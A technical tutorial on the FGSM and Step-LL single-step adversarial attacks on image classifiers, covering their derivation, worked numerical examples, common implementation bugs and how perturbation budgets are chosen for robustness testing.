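# FGSM and Step-LL: single-step attacks on image classifiers and how to test robustness with them

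## What single-step attacks are and what they are used to test

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the single-step least-likely-class attack (Step-LL) alter an image slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. They are called single-step attacks because each needs only one gradient computation per image. FGSM moves the image away from its true class, while Step-LL moves it towards the class that the network rates least likely. Researchers introduced both between 2014 and 2016 and have used them since to produce training images for more robust classifiers and to test whether a classifier resists adversarial changes. These tests are not enough to show that a classifier is robust, because it can withstand both attacks and still fail against one that takes a few more steps.

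### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each class. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores. These scores, called logits, can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class $i$ with logit $z_i$ gets probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

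Cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit a given label. For an image $x$ and a label $y$ it equals $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is close to zero when the network gives $y$ nearly all the probability and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Nothing in the formula requires $y$ to be the true class. Take a made-up classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat:

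| Class | Logit | Probability | Loss if this class is the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.12 | 2.14 |
| Aeroplane | 0 | 0.02 | 4.14 |

FGSM is designed to raise the 0.14 in the first row, and Step-LL is designed to lower the 4.14 in the last row. Either attack can stop the network from classifying the image as "cat".

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust them and lower the loss on the true labels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, that gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The attacks then use a one-line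 formula to turn the list into an altered image.

### Where the attacks came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network err. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. This worked on every network they studied, but it was too slow to repeat for a whole training set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM as a faster replacement in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so a single gradient can replace the long search for a damaging direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced least-likely-class targeting in *Adversarial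 Examples in the Physical World*, which used ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with many closely related classes. They found that merely pushing a network off the right answer could give uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. When they instead aimed at the least likely class, in many small steps, they got dogs classified as aeroplanes. The same three researchers reduced the method to one step in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), because they needed something fast enough for training on ImageNet. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) named it Step-LL in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

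### The terms of a test

Almost all the work on these two attacks measures the size of a perturbation with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The tester sets a perturbation budget, written ε, and the attack may change every pixel value by up to that amount. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. An adversarial example is then an image that differs from a natural one by no more than the budget and that the classifier gets wrong. But Kurakin and colleagues call every image that an attack produces "adversarial", whether or not it fools the network, and they point out that none of their methods is guaranteed to produce an image that does.

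The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST's handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, chosen to mislead that classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The L∞ budget is a convention that covers only some of the ways to attack a classifier. A real attacker could also rotate a picture, put a sticker on the object or replace the image altogether. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend these limits because they are exact enough to measure against, and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a classifier that withstands attacks within these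 limits may still fail under more realistic conditions.

Anyone reporting a test also has to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and computes the gradient on the network under test. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the image on another network and then submits it to the target, which works because different networks tend to share mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues first reported this transfer between networks. Among six small MNIST classifiers, images made to fool one caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another, depending on the pair. A transferred attack is one kind of black-box attack, which is any attack made without access to the model's inner workings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, still has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks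 and transferability.

The defence discussed most often is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network, adds the resulting images to the batch with their correct labels, and updates the weights. The developer has to generate new images each time because the network keeps changing. An undefended classifier is one with neither adversarial training nor any other defence.

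Some papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack, while others report the error rate, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The two are easy to confuse. For Step-LL on an undefended Inception v3, an ImageNet network from Google, Kurakin and colleagues report 29.5% accuracy at a budget of 16, and Tramèr and colleagues report a 69.6% error rate at practically the same budget. That error rate corresponds to 30.4% accuracy, so the two results differ by less than one percentage point.

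ImageNet papers often give a "top-5" figure beside the ordinary "top-1". Top-5 counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, which makes the network look much more accurate. Error rates also normally include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The Inception v3 in the 2016 measurements had a clean accuracy of 78.4%, so 21.6 percentage points of its error rate are not due to the attack.

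### What a failed attack proves

If a tester runs FGSM on an image and the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "dog", this shows that the classifier is not robust on that image within the attack's budget. Anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on the altered image again.

If the classifier still answers "cat", the tester has learned only that one altered image failed to fool it. Moving each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture up or down by exactly ε gives $2^{3072}$ possible images, and the budget also permits smaller changes. FGSM and Step-LL each try one image. They are good choices when the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide to the loss across the whole distance ε, but the tester does not know in advance whether it is.

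The mathematics of the asymmetry is short. What a tester wants to know about an image is the worst loss anywhere within the budget,

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x', y),$$

and for networks of useful size nobody can usually compute this exactly. An attack supplies one candidate $x'$, whose loss is at most the maximum. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. If the tester adds a second attack and counts an image as robust only when it survives both, the figure can fall or stay where it is, but it cannot rise.

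Carlini and colleagues use a term from security and call robustness a "negative goal". It is a claim that no attack succeeds, and no list of failed attacks can establish it. They also warn that attacks very often fail because someone has applied them incorrectly. The mistake is hard to notice because a broken attack and a strong defence both leave the classifier's measured accuracy high. Testing with random changes instead of gradients can also miss failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

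Without a mathematical proof, researchers have to argue that a network is robust from attacks that failed. For some networks, mostly ones designed for this purpose, they can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a given image. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, such proofs covered only small distances on ImageNet, and a proof for one set of images gave no guarantee for any other image.

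Early work on Step-LL shows how even careful researchers can overestimate a network's robustness. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Step-LL images and found that it became robust to every single-step attack they tried. They reported that multi-step attacks, which repeat small gradient steps within the same perturbation limit, still broke it. But because those attacks transferred poorly between networks, the researchers inferred that the network had some indirect protection against an attacker without access to it. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, tested the same network with single-step images computed on undefended networks. They found it substantially more vulnerable than expected and called its robustness to single-step attacks "misleading".

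If FGSM, Step-LL or both fail against a classifier, the classifier may be robust. The attack code may also be faulty, the gradient may no longer be useful for finding adversarial examples, or the network may have learned to recognise the images the attack produces. Telling these cases apart requires other attacks and some knowledge of how each defence works.

### What the attacks are good for in 2026

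Researchers still use single-step attacks mainly because adversarial training with multi-step attacks is slow. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack, needs several passes through the network for every image at every training step. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that this can make training excessively long. Single-step training avoids most of this computation.

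The best recent evidence that single-step training can save time without losing much robustness comes from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which reimplemented over twenty training methods and ran them with the same network designs, settings and data. It scored the networks with PGD and stronger tests, including AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks run together. On CIFAR-10, the strongest PGD-trained network kept 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack after 7,027 seconds of training. Two single-step methods that add safeguards to plain FGSM training came close in less than half the time. NuAT reached 50.1% in 2,937 seconds, and LIET reached 50.0% in 2,605. Plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds but reached only 37.3%. It is also prone to catastrophic overfitting, which *SORA* (2026) describes as accuracy under PGD dropping to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM climbs.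 Testing with FGSM would miss this failure, and Pan and Yao do not use it for scoring.

FGSM also serves as a quick check. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a white-box attack by repeated gradient steps needs on the order of 100 to 1,000 iterations to converge on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8, so a single-step run takes hundreds of times less computation. A developer can use it to find out in minutes that a defence does not work at all. It can also reveal a faulty multi-step attack, since one that does worse than a single-step attack probably has something wrong with it. Carlini and colleagues caution, though, that FGSM was "never intended to be a strong attack", and that an evaluation may include it but should never rely on it alone.

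The remaining use of single-step attacks is in transferred attacks, though the supporting evidence is old. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images on one ImageNet network, with a budget of 16, and submitted those that fooled it to three others. FGSM images fooled the second network in 47% to 59% of cases, depending on the pair. Images from the multi-step form of Step-LL almost always fooled the network they were made on, but transferred in only 9% to 15% of cases. The researchers guessed that many small steps fit an image too closely to one network, but did not investigate further. All four networks were undefended and closely related members of the Inception family. The result is therefore a reason to include single-step images in a transfer test, but only weak evidence that the same ranking would hold on the networks of 2026.

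## How to compute an FGSM and a Step-LL perturbation

There are far too many images within the budget to search for the worst one. FGSM instead uses a linear approximation of the loss near the original image, for which a simple formula gives the worst image. Step-LL does the same with a different label and the opposite sign.

### The FGSM formula

Write $J(x, y)$ for the cross-entropy loss of image $x$ on label $y$, and $g = \nabla_x J(x, y_{true})$ for its gradient with respect to the pixels. Adding a small change $\eta$ to the image changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each change times its gradient entry:

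$$J(x + \eta, y_{true}) \approx J(x, y_{true}) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i.$$

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every $|\eta_i|$ stays at or below ε. Each term involves one pixel value and the budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive the best change is +ε, and where it is negative the best change is −ε. The term contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$ in both cases. A pixel value with a zero gradient makes no difference to the estimate, and the sign function leaves it alone because sign(0) = 0. The result is

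$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\big),$$

and the estimated loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

The sign function comes from the L∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. A value with a weak gradient can therefore move as far as one with a strong gradient. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, the same derivation would give $\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, and values with stronger gradients would move further. Kurakin and colleagues also tried that version on ImageNet.

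A small ε can change a model's output a lot because all the pixels move at once. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the signed step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which lecture notes from MIT write as $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights that all have magnitude 0.01, and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about 0.96. A step of the same size with random signs typically shifts the output by about 0.017 in either direction, averaging zero.

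In practice, the computation has five steps:

1. Scale the image to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and express ε on the same scale.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss on the true label.
3. Backpropagate that loss to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Take the sign of every gradient entry, multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
5. Clip the image, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

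Clipping keeps the result a valid image. On the 0-to-255 scale with ε = 8, the formula would raise a value of 250 to 258, so it is clipped to 255. The clipping formula that Kurakin and colleagues give also limits the change in each value to ε. Multi-step attacks need this limit, but a single step of size ε cannot exceed it. Clipping weakens the attack on images with many values at the ends of the range, such as MNIST digits, whose black background can only get lighter. The derivation still holds, because each value moves as far as the valid range allows in the direction that raises the estimated loss.

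### Where FGSM is exact

For logistic regression, the simplest two-class classifier, FGSM finds the worst image in the budget and not merely an estimate of it. The classifier computes one number, $w^\top x + b$, and converts it into a probability. With the two labels written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, its loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)}\big).$$

This nonlinear loss always rises when $y(w^\top x + b)$ falls, so the attacker only has to make that linear expression as small as possible. The solution is $x' = x - \varepsilon y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$. FGSM gives the same image, because the gradient of the loss is $-yw$ times a positive number, which does not affect the sign.

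Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The signs depend only on the weights and the label, so the attack adds the same pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7. To a person, the pattern looks unrelated to either digit. No other perturbation within the L∞ budget can increase this model's loss more, so 99% is its worst-case error rate at that budget.

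Deep networks have no such guarantee. The researchers justify using FGSM on them by arguing that common designs behave largely linearly because that makes them easier to train. Rectified linear units, for example, pass positive inputs through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. But even on a purely linear classifier, FGSM can miss the worst image if there are three or more classes, because, as the same researchers point out, a single perturbation can seldom line up with the weights of every class.

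### The Step-LL formula

Step-LL needs no true label. The attacker takes the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, $y_{LL} = \arg\min_y p(y \mid x)$, and tries to raise $\log p(y_{LL} \mid x)$. The cross-entropy loss is the negative of that logarithm, so raising the one means lowering the other. Choosing the best change for each pixel value as before gives

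$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL})\big).$$

The computation differs from FGSM in the choice of label and in the subtraction:

1. Scale the image and ε as for FGSM.
2. Run the image through the network and find the class with the lowest logit.
3. Compute the loss with that class as the label.
4. Backpropagate that loss to the pixels, keeping both the label and the weights fixed.
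5. Take the sign of every gradient entry, multiply by ε and subtract the result from the image.
6. Clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.

Step-LL takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as FGSM, because the forward pass that ranks the classes also supplies the loss. When the goal is any wrong answer, Step-LL is an indirect method, as Tramèr and colleagues note. It makes an unlikely class more likely, and the true class stops being the top prediction only if that class, or another one that rises with it, gains enough.

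### Both directions in logits and probabilities

Writing the gradients in terms of logits shows which classes each attack favours. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla_x z_j.$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $1 - p_y$ equals the combined probability of all the other classes. Sharing the first term out among those classes gives the direction whose signs FGSM follows:

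$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla_x (z_j - z_y).$$

Each term is the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. For the cat photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for aeroplane, the dog direction has a weight of 0.12 and the aeroplane direction 0.02. FGSM will therefore mostly push the picture towards dog, unless the aeroplane logit is much more sensitive to the pixels.

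That emphasis makes sense because an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any other class has a higher logit than the true class, and the most likely of the other classes has the smallest gap to close. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) regroups the sum to show this. The gap between the two highest logits then has the largest coefficient, $1 - p_y$ when the prediction is correct, and the gaps between lower-ranked classes have smaller coefficients.

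Step-LL follows the signs of the negative gradient on its own label, which the same algebra turns into

$$-\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL}) = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x (z_{LL} - z_j).$$

The Step-LL direction raises the least likely class's logit relative to every other class's, with the most weight on the classes with the highest probabilities. When the network is confident and correct, the true class has nearly all the probability, so the direction is close to $\nabla_x (z_{LL} - z_y)$. In the cat example, raising aeroplane relative to cat has a weight of 0.87, and raising it relative to dog has a weight of 0.12.

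*Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a paper on targeted attacks, shows that at a network's last layer this gradient pulls the internal description of the image towards the target class's weights and away from the other classes' weights. It also finds that the pull fades over many iterations because the other classes' probabilities approach zero. A single Step-LL step avoids that problem because it starts where the target's probability is lowest. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) observes that, for targeted steps in general, the weight on the target's own logit is $1 - p_j$. This weight is large when the target is improbable, so a targeted step keeps information about classes that an untargeted step nearly ignores.

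The weights in the FGSM sum add up to $1 - p_y$, which is tiny when the network is confident in class $y$, while those in the Step-LL sum add up to $1 - p_{LL}$, which is close to 1. The sign function removes this difference in scale, unless the FGSM weights are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

### When there are only two classes

If the only classes are the true class $y$ and a rival $r$, each sum has a single term. FGSM follows $p_r \nabla_x (z_r - z_y)$. If the prediction is correct, the rival is the least likely class and Step-LL follows $p_y \nabla_x (z_r - z_y)$. The two expressions differ only by a positive factor, which doesn't affect the sign, so both attacks produce the same image.

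If the prediction is wrong, the true class is the least likely one. Step-LL then follows $p_r \nabla_x (z_y - z_r)$, the exact opposite of FGSM's direction, so it pushes the image towards the true class and may correct the error. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, warn of the same problem with DeepFool, an attack that moves an image to the nearest boundary between classes. If the image starts on the wrong side of the boundary, crossing it can correct the prediction. A tester who scores only the altered images would then credit the classifier with corrections that the attack made.

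Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits so that they could plot both logits in two dimensions, and compared FGSM with its targeted form on this simplified problem. With only two classes, the two attacks are the same on a correctly classified image in exact arithmetic, so any difference between them must come from rounding.

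With many classes, Step-LL rarely targets the true class by accident, because a network seldom ranks the true class last, even when it misclassifies the image. The undefended Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues tested ranked the true class among its top five of 1,000 for 94.0% of clean ImageNet images.

### A worked example with three classes

FGSM and Step-LL can produce different perturbations even on a small linear classifier with four input pixels. Suppose the image is $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true class is class 1. Each class's logit is the dot product of its weights and the pixel values, plus its bias.

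| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.705 |
| 2 | (4, 4, −4, 2) | −2 | 1 | 0.259 |
| 3 | (6, −6, −6, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0.035 |

In a linear classifier the gradient of each logit is simply its weights. Since the weights of class 1 are all zero, FGSM follows

$$0.259\,(4, 4, -4, 2) + 0.035\,(6, -6, -6, 2) \approx (1.25,\ 0.83,\ -1.25,\ 0.59),$$

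which has the signs (+, +, −, +). The two rivals disagree about the second pixel value, which would help class 2 by rising and class 3 by falling. Class 2 prevails because it is about seven times as probable.

Step-LL targets class 3 and follows

$$0.705\,(6, -6, -6, 2) + 0.259\,(2, -10, -2, 0) \approx (4.75,\ -6.83,\ -4.75,\ 1.41),$$

where the second bracket is the weights of class 3 minus those of class 2. The signs are (+, −, −, +), so the two attacks differ in one pixel value. At ε = 0.1 they give these results:

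| Image | Pixel values | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | −1 | Class 1 |
| FGSM | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | 2 | 2.4 | −0.2 | Class 2 |
| Step-LL | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Class 1 |

FGSM changes the predicted class, but Step-LL fails to. Along the FGSM direction, logit 2 equals $1 + 14\varepsilon$, so it passes the true class's logit of 2 once ε exceeds about 0.071. Along the Step-LL direction, logit 3 equals $-1 + 20\varepsilon$ and passes 2 only once ε exceeds 0.15. Logit 3 grows faster than logit 2 but needs a larger ε because it starts 3 below the true class's logit instead of 1.

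The Step-LL attack failed, but it still raised the loss on the true class from 0.35 to 0.71. FGSM raised it to 0.96. The straight-line estimate of the increase for FGSM was 0.39, but the actual increase was 0.61. The logits in this example are linear, so the gap comes entirely from the curvature of the loss function.

Dividing the weights of class 2 by four, giving (1, 1, −1, 0.5), and setting its bias to 0.25 reverses the ranking of the two attacks. The original image keeps the same logits and probabilities, and each attack follows the same signs. But class 2 now gains only $3.5\varepsilon$ under FGSM, so FGSM needs a budget above 0.286 to change the predicted class, while Step-LL still needs just over 0.15. At ε = 0.2, only Step-LL succeeds. FGSM favours the most likely rival class, even when another class responds more strongly to the pixels and would be easier to reach. The probabilities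 alone therefore don't determine which attack will do better on an image.

The original classifier also illustrates a weakness of the cross-entropy loss that Croce and Hein describe. Multiplying or dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the gradient of the loss without changing the classifier's predictions. Dividing all three logits by 10 makes class 2 only 1.22 times as probable as class 3. Class 3 then determines the sign for the second pixel value, because its weight there is −6, while class 2's is 4. As a result, FGSM moves in the same direction as Step-LL, (+, −, −, +), and fails at ε = 0.1.

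### Other choices of label

The most common variant of FGSM replaces the true label with the class that the network predicts. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this for testing, because a network trained on ordinary FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation. If the network classifies an image correctly, both versions give the same perturbation. If it misclassifies the image, the variant moves the image away from the wrong class and may correct the prediction, especially if the true class was a close second and so has the largest weight in the sum. With two classes, predicted-label FGSM always gives the same perturbation as Step-LL.

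A variant of Step-LL targets a random class instead of the least likely one. The tester should exclude the true class from the draw, because targeting it would help the classifier. Otherwise it would come up once in a thousand draws on ImageNet and once in ten on CIFAR-10. For producing training images, the choice of target makes little difference. Kurakin and colleagues trained one network on randomly targeted images and another on least-likely-class images, then attacked both with FGSM. The networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at any budget from 2 to 16. The experiment compared the images only as training data, so it does not show that the two attacks are equally strong.

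A tester can also aim at every wrong class in turn and keep any image that works. This finds the easier target in both versions of the three-class example, but it needs one gradient per target, so it is not strictly a single-step attack. Croce and Hein do something similar in AutoAttack, where two of the component attacks, both multi-step, try nine target classes each.

Two further variants use no label. One takes a step that makes the network's predicted probabilities more even. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest maximising the cross-entropy between the probabilities for the original image and those for the altered one. This second variant cannot work as a single step from the original image, because the gradient with respect to each logit is the new probability minus the old one, which is zero before the image has changed. An attacker would have to start from a slightly altered image.

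### Coding mistakes

Most errors in implementing these attacks weaken them, which makes the model look more robust than it is. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) cites this problem as a reason for publishing standard attack code.

FGSM adds its step to the image, while Step-LL subtracts it. Passing the least likely class to an ordinary FGSM function therefore gives the step the **wrong sign**, which pushes the image away from that class and usually towards the right answer. In the three-class example at ε = 0.1, this mistake raises the probability of the true class from 0.71 to 0.83. Running the attack with a very small ε and comparing the loss before and after can catch the mistake. The loss on the true label should rise under FGSM, and the loss on the least likely class should fall under Step-LL.

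The cleverhans report prints the FGSM formula with the raw gradient in place of its sign. Code written from that formula would change most images far too little. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 0.10 for an undefended Inception v3. No entry of the gradient can be larger than the norm, so on a typical image no pixel value would move by more than about a tenth of the budget.

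If the programmer leaves the network in training mode, the attack can compute the wrong gradient. Dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, stays active, so the attack computes the gradient of a thinned network and then tests the image on the full one. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, causes a similar problem because in training mode its output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Running the attack twice on the same image usually exposes active dropout, since the two perturbations will differ in many places. To catch the batch normalisation error, the programmer can attack an image alone and then as part of a batch, and compare the perturbations.

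**ε must be on the same scale as the image.** Many pipelines normalise an image before the network receives it, by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and a programmer takes the step after normalisation with ε = 8/255, each original pixel value changes by only 2/255, a quarter of the intended amount. The opposite mistake is to use ε = 8 on an image that runs from 0 to 1. This turns nearly every value into 0 or 1, and the attack appears to succeed because it has destroyed the picture. Normalisation doesn't affect the signs of the gradient, since it only divides by positive numbers, but it does affect the clip, because 0 and 1 are no longer the limits of a valid image. The safest approach is to treat normalisation as the network's first layer, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values.

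Published budgets can cause the same confusion. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images whose preprocessed values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their ε is not a tenth of the pixel range. Their best-known picture, a panda that the network GoogLeNet misclassifies, has ε = 0.007. With GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values, this equals one unit on the 0-to-255 scale, but on a plain 0-to-1 scale the same unit is about 0.004. Papernot and colleagues therefore leave it to users of their library to report how they preprocessed their data.

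The three-class classifier can be used to test new attack code. With ε = 0.1, FGSM should return (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) and Step-LL should return (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Starting the first pixel value at 0.95 tests the clipping, since FGSM always raises that value and must stop at 1. On a real network, the programmer should also convert the altered image back to pixel values and measure the largest change, which should equal ε unless clipping has reduced it.

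## How to choose the size of the perturbation

In the formulas for FGSM and Step-LL, ε is both the budget and the length of the single step. The tester chooses the budget by deciding how large a change the classifier should tolerate. The attack can use a step shorter than the budget, which sometimes works better.

### Reasons for particular budgets

A perturbation budget makes sense only if no change within it alters the image's correct label. If a perturbation within the budget could turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that changed its answer from 3 to 8 would be correct.

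Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not treat two images differently if the difference is too small for an image file to record. An ordinary file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Their panda picture has an ε of one level, the smallest change that an 8-bit file can hold. This argument supports only very small budgets, and not a budget of 8 or 16 levels, which any ordinary camera would record.

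Researchers justify larger budgets by what people can see. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or less on ImageNet because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all, and because the attacks already caused many errors within that limit. More recent measurements suggest that 16 is a high limit. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compares attacked images with the originals using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The average was 0.85 at a budget of 8, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32, and the researchers decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that a budget of 8 distorted images about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, by a learned measure of visual distance, and that the change was visible on close inspection in a minority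 of images. FGSM perturbations may well be more visible than those of other attacks at the same ε, since Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks produced finer perturbations.

MNIST allows much larger budgets because nearly every pixel is either ink or background. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and noted that people can still read the digits. At that budget, a background pixel can rise no higher than 0.25 and an ink pixel can fall no lower than 0.75, so a threshold at 0.5 recovers the original digit. The same threshold works at ε = 0.3, which Kurakin and colleagues also tried on MNIST. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn ink and background the same grey. That easy fix at smaller budgets is one reason not to expect robustness on MNIST to carry over to photographs, where 0.3 would mean a change of about 76 levels out of 255.

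### Budgets in use in 2026

Many researchers now take their budgets from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all the robust models on its leaderboards. Those for L∞ attacks were:

| Dataset | Budget | On the 0-to-1 scale | Models | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0314 | 98 | 53.4% |
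| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.0314 | 38 | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.0157 | 30 | 46.7% |

The ImageNet budget is a quarter of the limit that Kurakin and colleagues chose in 2016 and half the CIFAR-10 budget, yet the average ImageNet model scores lower than the average CIFAR-10 model. The two tasks differ in image size and number of classes, so a smaller ε does not mean an easier test. Both budgets are also in current use outside the leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 4/255 to train and test its ImageNet models, and *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, defaults to 8/255.

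Other kinds of image need their own budgets. *SORA* uses 8/255 for most datasets but 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, to keep the changes hard to see and avoid altering the true label. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, turned gold prices into chart images and had networks predict whether the price would rise the next day. Ordinarily trained networks deteriorated sharply at budgets between 0.25/255 and 1/255, and Ma treated 2/255 as a stress test. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), however, calls 2/255 "extreme low".

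### Converting between scales

Dividing by 255 converts a budget from the 0-to-255 scale to the 0-to-1 scale. If the attack works on normalised inputs, the tester must also divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each colour channel $c$. Subtracting the mean does not affect the size of a change, so the budget becomes

$$\varepsilon_c = \frac{\varepsilon_{0\text{–}255}}{255\,\sigma_c}.$$

With the means and standard deviations in common use for ImageNet, a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale converts as follows:

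| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised ε | Valid normalised range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | 0.0685 | −2.12 to 2.25 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.0700 | −2.04 to 2.43 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | 0.0697 | −1.80 to 2.64 |

A reader who assumes that a paper's "ε = 0.07" is on the 0-to-1 scale would take it for nearly 18 levels instead of 4. Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so the same number of levels gives an ε twice as large, and 0.0314 means 4 levels there but 8 on the 0-to-1 scale. Ma avoids the ambiguity by always defining the budget on raw pixels and converting it only to run the attack.

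Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they applied it to preprocessed images. On raw pixels from 0 to 1, 0.1 would be 25.5 levels, more than three times the current standard. Their preprocessed values were about twice as spread out as raw CIFAR-10 pixels, which have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the preprocessing only rescaled the pixels, 0.1 would therefore correspond to about 13 levels. Even this estimate fails if they used contrast normalisation, which rescales each image by a different factor, or whitening, which mixes neighbouring pixels. A limit on each processed value then no longer sets one limit on each raw value. The 87% error rate they reported at this ε is therefore not comparable with a modern result at 0.1 or 8/255.

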